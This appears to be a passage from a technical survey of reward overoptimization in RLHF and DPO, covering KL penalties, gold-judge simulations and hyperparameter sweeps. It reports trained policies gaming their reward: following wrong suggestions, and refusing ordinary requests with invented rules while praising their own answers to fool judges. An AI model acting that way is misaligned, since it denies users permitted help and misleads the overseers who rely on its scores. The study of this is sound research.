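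|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference model) | 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.98 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.04 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the unhelpful response to the accurate one, so reward and quality rise together. Quality peaks at about 0.70 when β is near 0.67. At lower values of β, further gains in reward come mainly from making the flattering response more likely. A developer who tried β values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and kept the run with the highest average reward would choose 0.25, which gives lower quality than not training.

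Testing the reward model beforehand would have given little warning. On the reference model's own responses, the reward model's scores have a high correlation with true quality, 0.83, because the response it misjudges is only 1% of them.

Making the bad response rarer at the start delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the flattering response becomes more common than the accurate one once β falls below about 0.26. If the flattering response started out a hundred times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, this would happen once β fell below about 0.12, roughly half the earlier threshold.

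*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a reward model could badly overrate a rare response. Its example has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The training data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so fully minimizing the loss pushes that score to infinity. A policy trained with a very weak KL penalty would then always give the third response, whose true reward is 0.

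A real reward model's scores don't go to infinity as they do in the example, because the model is a neural network that shares what it learns across similar responses, and developers usually stop training it early. But it is still likely to score unusual responses badly, since it has the least data about them, and reducing β lets the policy produce more of them.

### Scores that share the reward's errors

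Picking the top-scoring run can also amplify unintended traits. Shapira and colleagues analyzed best-of-n, which keeps the highest-reward response out of n that a model writes. The expected change in a trait is n · Cov(t, Uⁿ⁻¹), where t is the trait's value for a response and U is the share of responses that score no higher than that one. The same formula applies to finished runs if their settings are random draws. Suppose average answer length has a standard deviation of 40 words across 20 runs and a correlation of 0.6 with the score. If both are normally distributed, the winner's answers should average about 45 words longer than the typical run's.

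Whether selection corrects the faults of training or adds to them depends on where the selecting score gets its errors. Write the training reward as r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the reward model's error. Suppose that a judge's score is q plus a fraction c of the same error, plus noise unrelated to r. As β falls, the judge's average score changes at the rate

Cov(q, r) + c · Cov(e, r)

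When c is 0, this rate equals the rate at which true quality changes, so the judge's average score peaks at the same β as quality, even if the judge is often wrong about individual responses. When c is 1, the rate is Var(r), so the judge's average score, like the training reward, is always highest at the smallest β.

In the three-response example, the reward model's only error is the 3 points it adds to the flattering response. A judge that shares half of this error gives average scores of 0.73, 0.84 and 0.73 at β values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The top-scoring run, at 0.5, is almost as good as the best of the three. A judge that shares three-quarters of the error gives 0.75, 0.93 and 1.12, so the top-scoring run is the worst one, at 0.25. The choice changes from 0.5 to 0.25 when the judge shares about 59% of the error, so even a judge that is partly independent of the reward model can pick the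 worst run. Adding more prompts would not help, because averaging reduces random error but not the shared error.

Training a second reward model on different data does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained policies with the first and tested them with the second, and the two reward models tended to give the same response similar scores. Such a test can catch a policy that has merely memorized good answers to its training prompts. It is much less likely to catch a bias that came from the raters or from the kind of network used, because both reward models would have it.

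Mukobi and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. RLHF raised their instruction-tuned model's reward considerably, but GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model to the starting model only 48% of the time. Their own method, SuperHF, raised the reward further and won 65% of the time against the same starting model. Each figure appears to rest on only about twenty comparisons, and GPT-4's preferences among the eight models were partly circular. The results therefore show only that a different judge may not prefer a model whose reward has risen a lot.

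Human ratings can also contain the same errors as the training reward. Gao and colleagues point out that raters sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. In their example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model trained on such ratings learns the mistake, and new raters looking from the same angle would probably repeat it.

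### Extreme errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can completely fail to limit the damage from reward errors if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but their true quality can be no better than the reference model's.

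In the proof, a policy raises the total probability of responses with reward above a very high threshold t to c/t. Each of these responses has a reward of at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence from the original policy is about (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r > t) ), where P(r > t) is the original probability of these responses. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, this divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows.

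Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy could raise the average reward by at least 10 points by giving responses with rewards above 100,000 once in every 10,000 answers. This would require a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.0025 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats.

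Heavy-tailed errors would also undermine selection among runs. Kwa and colleagues showed that, under somewhat stricter conditions, including errors that are independent of quality, the expected true quality of a candidate chosen for its high score approaches the average as that score becomes extreme. The share of the winner's lead that reflects true quality goes to zero, whereas it would stay fixed if the errors were normally distributed. This is a greater concern for unbounded reward scores than for win rates, because averages over hundreds of win-or-lose judgments don't have heavy-tailed errors.

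Light-tailed errors are safer if they are also independent of quality. If r = q + e, and q and e are independent, the covariance rule gives Cov(q, r) = Var(q), so true quality rises whenever β falls. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also light-tailed, true quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound.

They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score extremely highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but these reward models don't seem to have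 the heavy tails that the theorem requires.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the less plausible one. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall during optimization, and Kwa and colleagues think this was most likely because errors depend on quality, not because they are heavy-tailed. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the score is exact except for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it has a large but unbiased random error. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors. The paper says the average quality of these responses approaches 0 under extreme selection, but working through the example gives 1. With either limit, quality stops improving however high the score goes.

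The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. A bounded reward rules out such policies, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping rewards can create new errors when very large values are real, as with a trader's profits and losses.

### How real training runs differ

The covariance rule describes exact optima, which real training does not reach. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived a version that holds for any single update, however imperfect. If ω is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the average of a trait t changes by Cov(ω, t). This covariance is one term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The other term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text of the prompt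 and response.

An ideal update raises a response's probability according to its reward. In practice, an update also changes the probabilities of responses that resemble the rewarded ones, so a trait can spread even if the ideal formula doesn't link it to reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four answer options, rewarding only correct answers, and included another person's suggested answer in each prompt. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. It didn't when they were right 25% of the time, which is chance level, or 10%. Following a good suggestion earned reward, so training reinforced the habit of following suggestions even though the reward was accurate. A developer who chose among these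 runs by their reward on similar prompts would have counted the habit as a success.

The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in this habit. This shows that the sampling was accurate, but it is weak evidence about what causes traits to spread, because the equation is true by definition. A second experiment tested a prediction that could more easily have failed. The researchers tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity during training on math problems. Features that initially correlated positively with reward generally grew stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally weakened, mostly within the first five updates. The initial correlations did not predict how large these changes would be.

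Real runs can also become unstable when β is small. Mukobi and colleagues varied β in RLHF with PPO and kept the other settings fixed:

| β | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 |
| 0.01 | −2.84 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 |
| 0.10 | −2.77 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 |
| 0.20 | **−1.85** |
| 0.25 | −2.07 |
| 0.30 | −2.21 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 |
| 0.40 | −2.13 |

The highest reward came at β = 0.2, and the four smallest values of β did worst. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the poor results to unstable training. In their wider sweeps, 37% of RLHF runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward. Choosing by reward would have avoided the smallest values of β here because training failed at those values, not because the reward model penalized excessive drift.

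The other settings came from the best RLHF run, which used a β of 0.2, so the comparison favors that value. Smaller values might have worked with a lower learning rate. Each average covers 400 responses and has a standard error of roughly 0.09, judging by the spread of rewards for another of the paper's RLHF models. The differences among the values from 0.25 to 0.40 are therefore too small to interpret, but the drop below 0.15 is large enough to interpret.

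When training stayed stable, the run with the smallest penalty did earn the most reward. SuperHF replaces PPO with a simpler procedure in which the model writes 16 responses to a prompt and is trained to imitate the one with the highest reward. Its KL penalty takes a slightly different form, so the exact formulas don't apply to it. In a comparison of two runs, the one without a penalty earned slightly more reward than the one with a coefficient of 0.35, but its responses to different prompts became very similar. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, a model trained without the penalty replied that the conversation violated community standards and could not continue. The run with the penalty kept almost all of the original variety.

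## Experiments in which a stronger model plays the human

Theory predicts that a model's true quality can fall while its reward keeps rising, but it doesn't predict when this will happen in a real training run. To find out, researchers measure quality at many points during training, often with a large model in place of costly human raters. They call this large model the gold judge and treat its scores as the true quality.

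### How the experiments work

The gold judge compares pairs of responses and marks the better one in each. A smaller reward model, called the proxy, learns from these labels as it would from human ones. The policy then trains on the proxy's scores alone. At regular intervals, the researchers have the gold judge score the policy's responses.

If the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the policy is exploiting errors in the proxy. Researchers call this overoptimization. In a real project, developers see only the proxy score unless they also pay for human ratings.

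These experiments follow a design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. Their gold judge, which played the human, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the proxy reward models trained on those labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

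In one example, a model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 attempts, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold judge. With 100 attempts, the top response described a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold judge. With 30,000 attempts, it described a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55. Gao and colleagues note that single questions don't follow the trend as cleanly as averages do. The gold judge also wrongly rated the pothole above the sponge.

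### Where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe how the gold score changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. This β is not the KL coefficient. A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner.

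The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β exp(α/β − 1).

The formulas also give the fraction of the peak gain lost by stopping at the wrong distance, which doesn't depend on α or β. A reinforcement-learning run that stops at k times the peak distance keeps k(1 − log k) of the peak gain. This is 85% at half the peak distance, 61% at twice the peak distance, and zero at about 2.7 times. Best-of-n keeps 75% at half the peak distance and nothing at twice the peak distance. Stopping too early by some factor therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

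Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of PPO steps. Under the formula, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore fall back to its starting quality by about step 2,700. The formula is less reliable for the first steps of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They also checked that the reinforcement-learning formula could predict later parts of a run from earlier ones, but they had chosen that formula after seeing all the data.

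A developer can't use these formulas to decide when to stop, because fitting α and β requires gold scores. The proxy score doesn't show when to stop either, because it kept rising roughly in proportion to d. Ranking checkpoints by it would generally favor the last one.

Larger proxies delayed and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

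Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, for example, still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that use a proxy when generating responses. In that analysis, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

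### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL distance but left the gold score unchanged, widening the gap between them.

The theory explains why the proxy score rose. The exact solution of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, whereas a run without a penalty can diverge in ways that don't raise the proxy reward. But a policy that gains more proxy reward for the same divergence can also gain more from the proxy's errors. If a developer compared a penalized and an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence, the penalized run would have the higher proxy score even though the gold judge rated them the same.

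The penalty acted like early stopping because it made KL level off instead of continuing to climb, so the developer doesn't have to stop the run at the right moment. But the developer still has to choose the KL coefficient, and the proxy score doesn't show which value would stop the policy near its peak.

These results come from one 1.2-billion-parameter policy and one reward model of the same size, using mostly default PPO settings, so other settings might give different results. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

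### DPO and related methods

Too much training also makes DPO's results worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the KL coefficient β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

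People labeled the 92,000 training pairs, and GPT-4 served as the gold judge only in the evaluation. A falling win rate could therefore partly reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and the human raters'.

Win rates were highest when the policy had drifted a moderate amount from the reference model. A large β kept the policy close to the reference model and limited its improvement, while a small β let it drift past the point where win rates peaked. The runs with the smallest β did best about a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse. At 128 pairs per update, that is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150.

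The best β therefore depends on when training stops. Small values of β did better at an earlier checkpoint than at the end of training, so if a sweep saves only the final models, researchers can't tell whether a β was bad or the run went on too long.

Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so the exact location of any peak is uncertain. The overall shape is better supported, because it appeared with all three methods and again in a smaller test with another model and dataset.

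Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so training can always lower the loss by widening it further. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalizes going past it. The SLiC loss stops falling once the gap reaches a target but doesn't penalize a larger one, and SLiC performed much like DPO.

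Larger models also overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect on when quality peaked. The results probably differ because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

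Rafailov and colleagues explain how DPO can go wrong even though it has no proxy to exploit. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the training pairs. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero while nearly all the probability goes to the third response, which nobody has judged.

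The researchers also trained small networks on a single preference in an artificial task, where they could track the probability of every possible sequence. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

In the summarization experiments, win rates at first improved as the model became less likely to produce the preferred responses from the training data, and fell only when that likelihood dropped further. Win rates still fell when a length penalty was added to the training objective, so longer summaries were not the only problem.

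Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had a clear relationship with win rate, so these statistics did not help to identify the good models. Mahadik and colleagues' poor results from choosing by validation loss are consistent with this.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can reduce a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses by retraining it on comparisons of the policy's new responses.

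Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term adds βd log k to the result of a single round. If every round stopped at its own peak, each would add as much as the first, so four rounds would produce four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

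Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the gold judge labeled responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The researchers repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

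In the first round, the gold score turned negative once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When the researchers pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round. The improvements became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it gave the reward model four times as much data. Training it on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also worked much better than the first round, which used the same amount of data. Comparisons of responses from an already trained policy therefore seem more useful, although the newest-only training had just four seeds. Combining the reward models from different rounds, instead of their data, did less well with the smaller proxy.

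Starting each round from the previous round's policy was much less successful, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and its own starting point improved the score steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. A badly chosen checkpoint can therefore do more damage when it becomes the starting point for further training.

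These experiments don't directly test Gao and colleagues' prediction. Their formula assumes that the distances covered in each round add up, which might be true when each round continues from the last. That approach did worst, and the best one started every round from the same point.

### Language models as the training judge

More recent experiments replace the small reward model with an AI judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

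When judges scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges led to higher peaks and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, with or without a KL penalty.

A judge can match the gold judge closely on a fixed test and still train a poor policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this with creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit users' votes for stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges on its labels. Some judges answered directly, and others reasoned first.

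The reasoning judges matched the gold judge's labels more often than the judges that answered directly, at every size. But in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses for the judge to compare, the judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than more accurate versions from later in training. These results suggest that choosing reward models by held-out accuracy, as OpenAI did for its summarization project, may not produce the best policy.

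The choice of checkpoint could also reverse a comparison. One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time. Another policy, trained with a version of the same judge model that had not been fine-tuned, had a lower peak but was ahead at step 460, with a rating of 542.

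Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges got much better gold scores than policies trained with judges that didn't reason. Their result seems to differ from the one above because their reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges only with reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies again earned high training scores and low gold scores.

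Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. When they repeated part of the evaluation with another judge, the results were inconclusive. The advantage of direct answers may therefore depend partly on which gold judge they used.

### When the gold judge is fooled

The high gold scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment were misleading. Policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their gold scores rose quickly. The researchers read roughly 100 responses from one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with invented rules, and praised its own answer.

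The gold judge gave these responses high scores even though its instructions already included looking for responses written to manipulate the score. The researchers tried to strengthen those instructions, but this did not solve the problem.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts, a different judge and direct comparisons between responses. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on them. That policy had also learned to write text aimed at the judge. The policies based on the other two starting models did not reach this level.

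Having the proxy imitate the gold judge's reasoning may have made the problem harder to detect, because the proxy probably copies the errors in that reasoning too. The policy can no longer gain much from errors that the gold judge would catch, so the remaining ways to raise its reward are ones that fool both judges. The theory describes this case, in which the score used for selection shares the errors of the training reward.

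The judge, GPT-4.1, came from a different model family and had no part in the training, but using it did not solve the problem here. A developer choosing by gold score or by the creative-writing benchmark would have ranked this policy near the top, though reading a few responses would have been enough to reject it.

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might fail once models could manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own policies were not powerful enough to do. Manipulating the proxy may not require a very capable model, since Liu and colleagues' policy had only 8 billion parameters and found its method through trial and error.

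### Timing and size of the decline

A gold judge can reveal a problem even when it makes mistakes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and GPT-4o mini checked which ones a response met. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so using it for every training response would have been expensive.

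On the medical benchmark, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. The size of the gap alone doesn't prove overoptimization, because one judge may give higher scores overall. But a constant difference between judges would shift a whole curve by the same amount, so it can't explain why the gold score fell while the other rose.

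Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also looked at which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly marked as met and how the policy's writing changed. Both suggested that the policy had learned to rely on templates. These checks matter because Liu and colleagues' gold judge had the opposite fault, with its errors growing in the policy's favor.

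The table shows results for ordinary training, without the paper's proposed method. The training reward is the average score on questions like those used in training. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Policy size | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 96.9 |
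| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 97.2 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 96.2 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 92.7 |

All six policies had training rewards above 92%, but their gold scores were between 3 and 22 points below the peak. The training reward gave almost no indication of how much quality had been lost. Part of each drop is luck, because the peak is the highest of about 30 measurements. Luck is unlikely to explain the drops of 16 points or more on the science benchmark, however.

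The proposed method randomly leaves out some criteria in each training step. It reduced the later decline in most cases but changed the peaks by a few points at most. A developer who could afford to use the stronger judge to find the peak would therefore have gotten most of the method's benefit by stopping training near that point.

Across these simulations, overoptimization often causes quality to peak well before training ends. Larger reward models and more comparisons delay the peak. The number of steps before the peak doesn't carry over from one project to another, because it depends on the learning rate, the data and the judge.

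The size of the decline with real people is harder to estimate. Simulations may exaggerate it, since most use proxies far smaller than the gold judge and some use a very weak KL penalty or none. But the gold judge and the proxy are often similar kinds of model, so the proxy may predict the judge's preferences more easily than it could predict people's, which would lead the simulation to understate the decline.

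Gao and colleagues' gold judge always labeled the response it scored higher as the better one, whereas people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. In *AlpacaFarm*, adding this kind of variation to the simulated raters affected whether the win rate peaked early.

These simulations also cannot measure the harm when raters prefer a response that only appears to do what they want, because whichever response the gold judge prefers counts as the better one.

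## Large sweeps scored in several ways

A sweep scored on many benchmarks can show whether the choice of score changes which settings win. Mahadik and colleagues built their DPO sweep to test this. The 295-point Elo gap between the best and worst 4-billion-parameter models comes from the same sweep.

They used five base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass through about 259,000 preference pairs from the Olmo 3 project, or 2,031 updates. They tried the same nine configurations on every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Extra configurations, mostly at other learning rates, brought the total to 70.

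An AI judge scored four of the eleven benchmarks, all for chat: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and an Elo rating from comparisons with other models' answers. The other seven had fixed answers or rules that a program can check, and covered science, school mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following exact instructions. To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each configuration was above or below the average for its model size on each benchmark, then averaged these figures.

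They rated each way of choosing by its regret, which runs from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst:

regret = (best score − chosen configuration's score) / (best score − worst score)

Regret doesn't show how much was at stake, because a regret of 1 can be a small loss if all the configurations are similar.

To compare two scores, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a configuration's positions in the two rankings, and there are n configurations, the correlation is

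ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With nine configurations, swapping the top two lowers it only to 0.98, so two scores can be almost perfectly correlated even if they rank different configurations first. Unrelated rankings of nine configurations also often have a correlation of at least 0.35 in either direction, because the standard deviation of the correlation is about 0.35.

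### Which scores agree

Choosing by validation loss gave about the same average regret as choosing at random. For the smallest model, the configuration with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks. To remove the effect of β on the loss, the researchers also compared learning rates separately at each β. The rank correlation between loss and the average of all eleven benchmarks still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

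The share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly, another statistic from training, does not change when β rescales the rewards. At fixed β, it ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models, but its correlations for the three larger models were between −0.40 and 0.11.

The chat benchmarks agreed with one another fairly well. Their average rank correlation was between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the fixed-answer benchmarks. Some pairs of fixed-answer benchmarks agreed strongly and others disagreed strongly, as one would expect if a configuration that helps with mathematics hurts something else, so their low average doesn't mean they are mostly noise. The chat benchmarks all use a judge to decide which response is better, so they have more in common, including any bias the judge has.

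Replacing the judge made little difference for most models. The researchers had Qwen3-Next-80B and Google's Gemma 4 31B score the same responses. For the four larger models, the two judges' combined chat rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. Their rankings on individual benchmarks were less consistent. At 14 billion parameters, for example, the correlation on MT-Bench was only 0.45.

At 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation between the judges' combined rankings was −0.27. With nine configurations, unrelated rankings could easily produce a correlation of this size, so it is weak evidence that the judges had opposite preferences. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's responses may have been too similar to tell apart. They warn against using very small models as stand-ins when choosing settings.

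They also caution that judges can agree because they share biases or because they used the same prompts and scoring procedures. Liu and colleagues' policy, for example, fooled two judges from different families. Training luck can also produce agreement. The researchers trained each configuration with only one random seed, and both judges read the same responses, so a run that turned out unusually well by chance would score well with both.

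Averaging benchmarks can hide disagreement. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the chat benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.87 or higher, but AlpacaEval correlated negatively with all three. They suspect the cause is AlpacaEval's scoring method, in which the judge gives a one-word verdict without explaining it. AlpacaEval was also the only one of the four scores adjusted for length, which could matter if the configurations produced responses of different lengths.

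### The two groups pick different learning rates

The table shows the best configuration for each model according to the chat benchmarks and the fixed-answer benchmarks. Learning rates are in millionths.

| Model | Chat: learning rate | Chat: β | Fixed-answer: learning rate | Fixed-answer: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
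| Qwen3 8B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 |

Six of the eight models scored best on the chat benchmarks at a lower learning rate than on the fixed-answer benchmarks. The exceptions were the smallest model in each family. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, the best rate for the chat benchmarks was a tenth of the best rate for the fixed-answer benchmarks.

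Choosing by AI-judge win rate mostly led to lower learning rates. This suggests that the judges were not rewarding drift for its own sake, since higher rates move the policy further in the same number of steps. Nor do fixed-answer benchmarks simply favor more cautious training. For the larger models, a developer who used them to guard against lost abilities would have chosen the more aggressive settings.

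Several of these choices are at the edge of the range tested. The lowest learning rate tested scored best on the chat benchmarks for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, so an even lower one might have done better.

### Do AI judges favor a small β?

β = 0.01 looks like a clear winner at first. In the main sweep, it had the highest average across all eleven benchmarks at every Qwen size. It was also the lowest β in the grid. That result says little about judges, however, because seven of the eleven benchmarks don't use one. On the chat benchmarks alone, 0.01 won at four of the five sizes, and two of those wins had no real competition: at the winning learning rates for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, the researchers tried no other β.

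The best β also differed much less between the two groups of benchmarks than the best learning rate did. It was the same in both groups for five of the eight models in the table. For two of the others, the β that scored best with the judges was smaller than the one that scored best on the other benchmarks, and for one it was larger.

Stronger evidence for a small β comes from Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO at five values of β and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

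| β | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% |
| 0.10 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 6.6% |

The supervised model scored 6.8%, so DPO with the largest β brought no improvement on this measure. The lowest β tested was again the best. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for β. Over most of that range, Qu and colleagues' model had lost about half its score or more.

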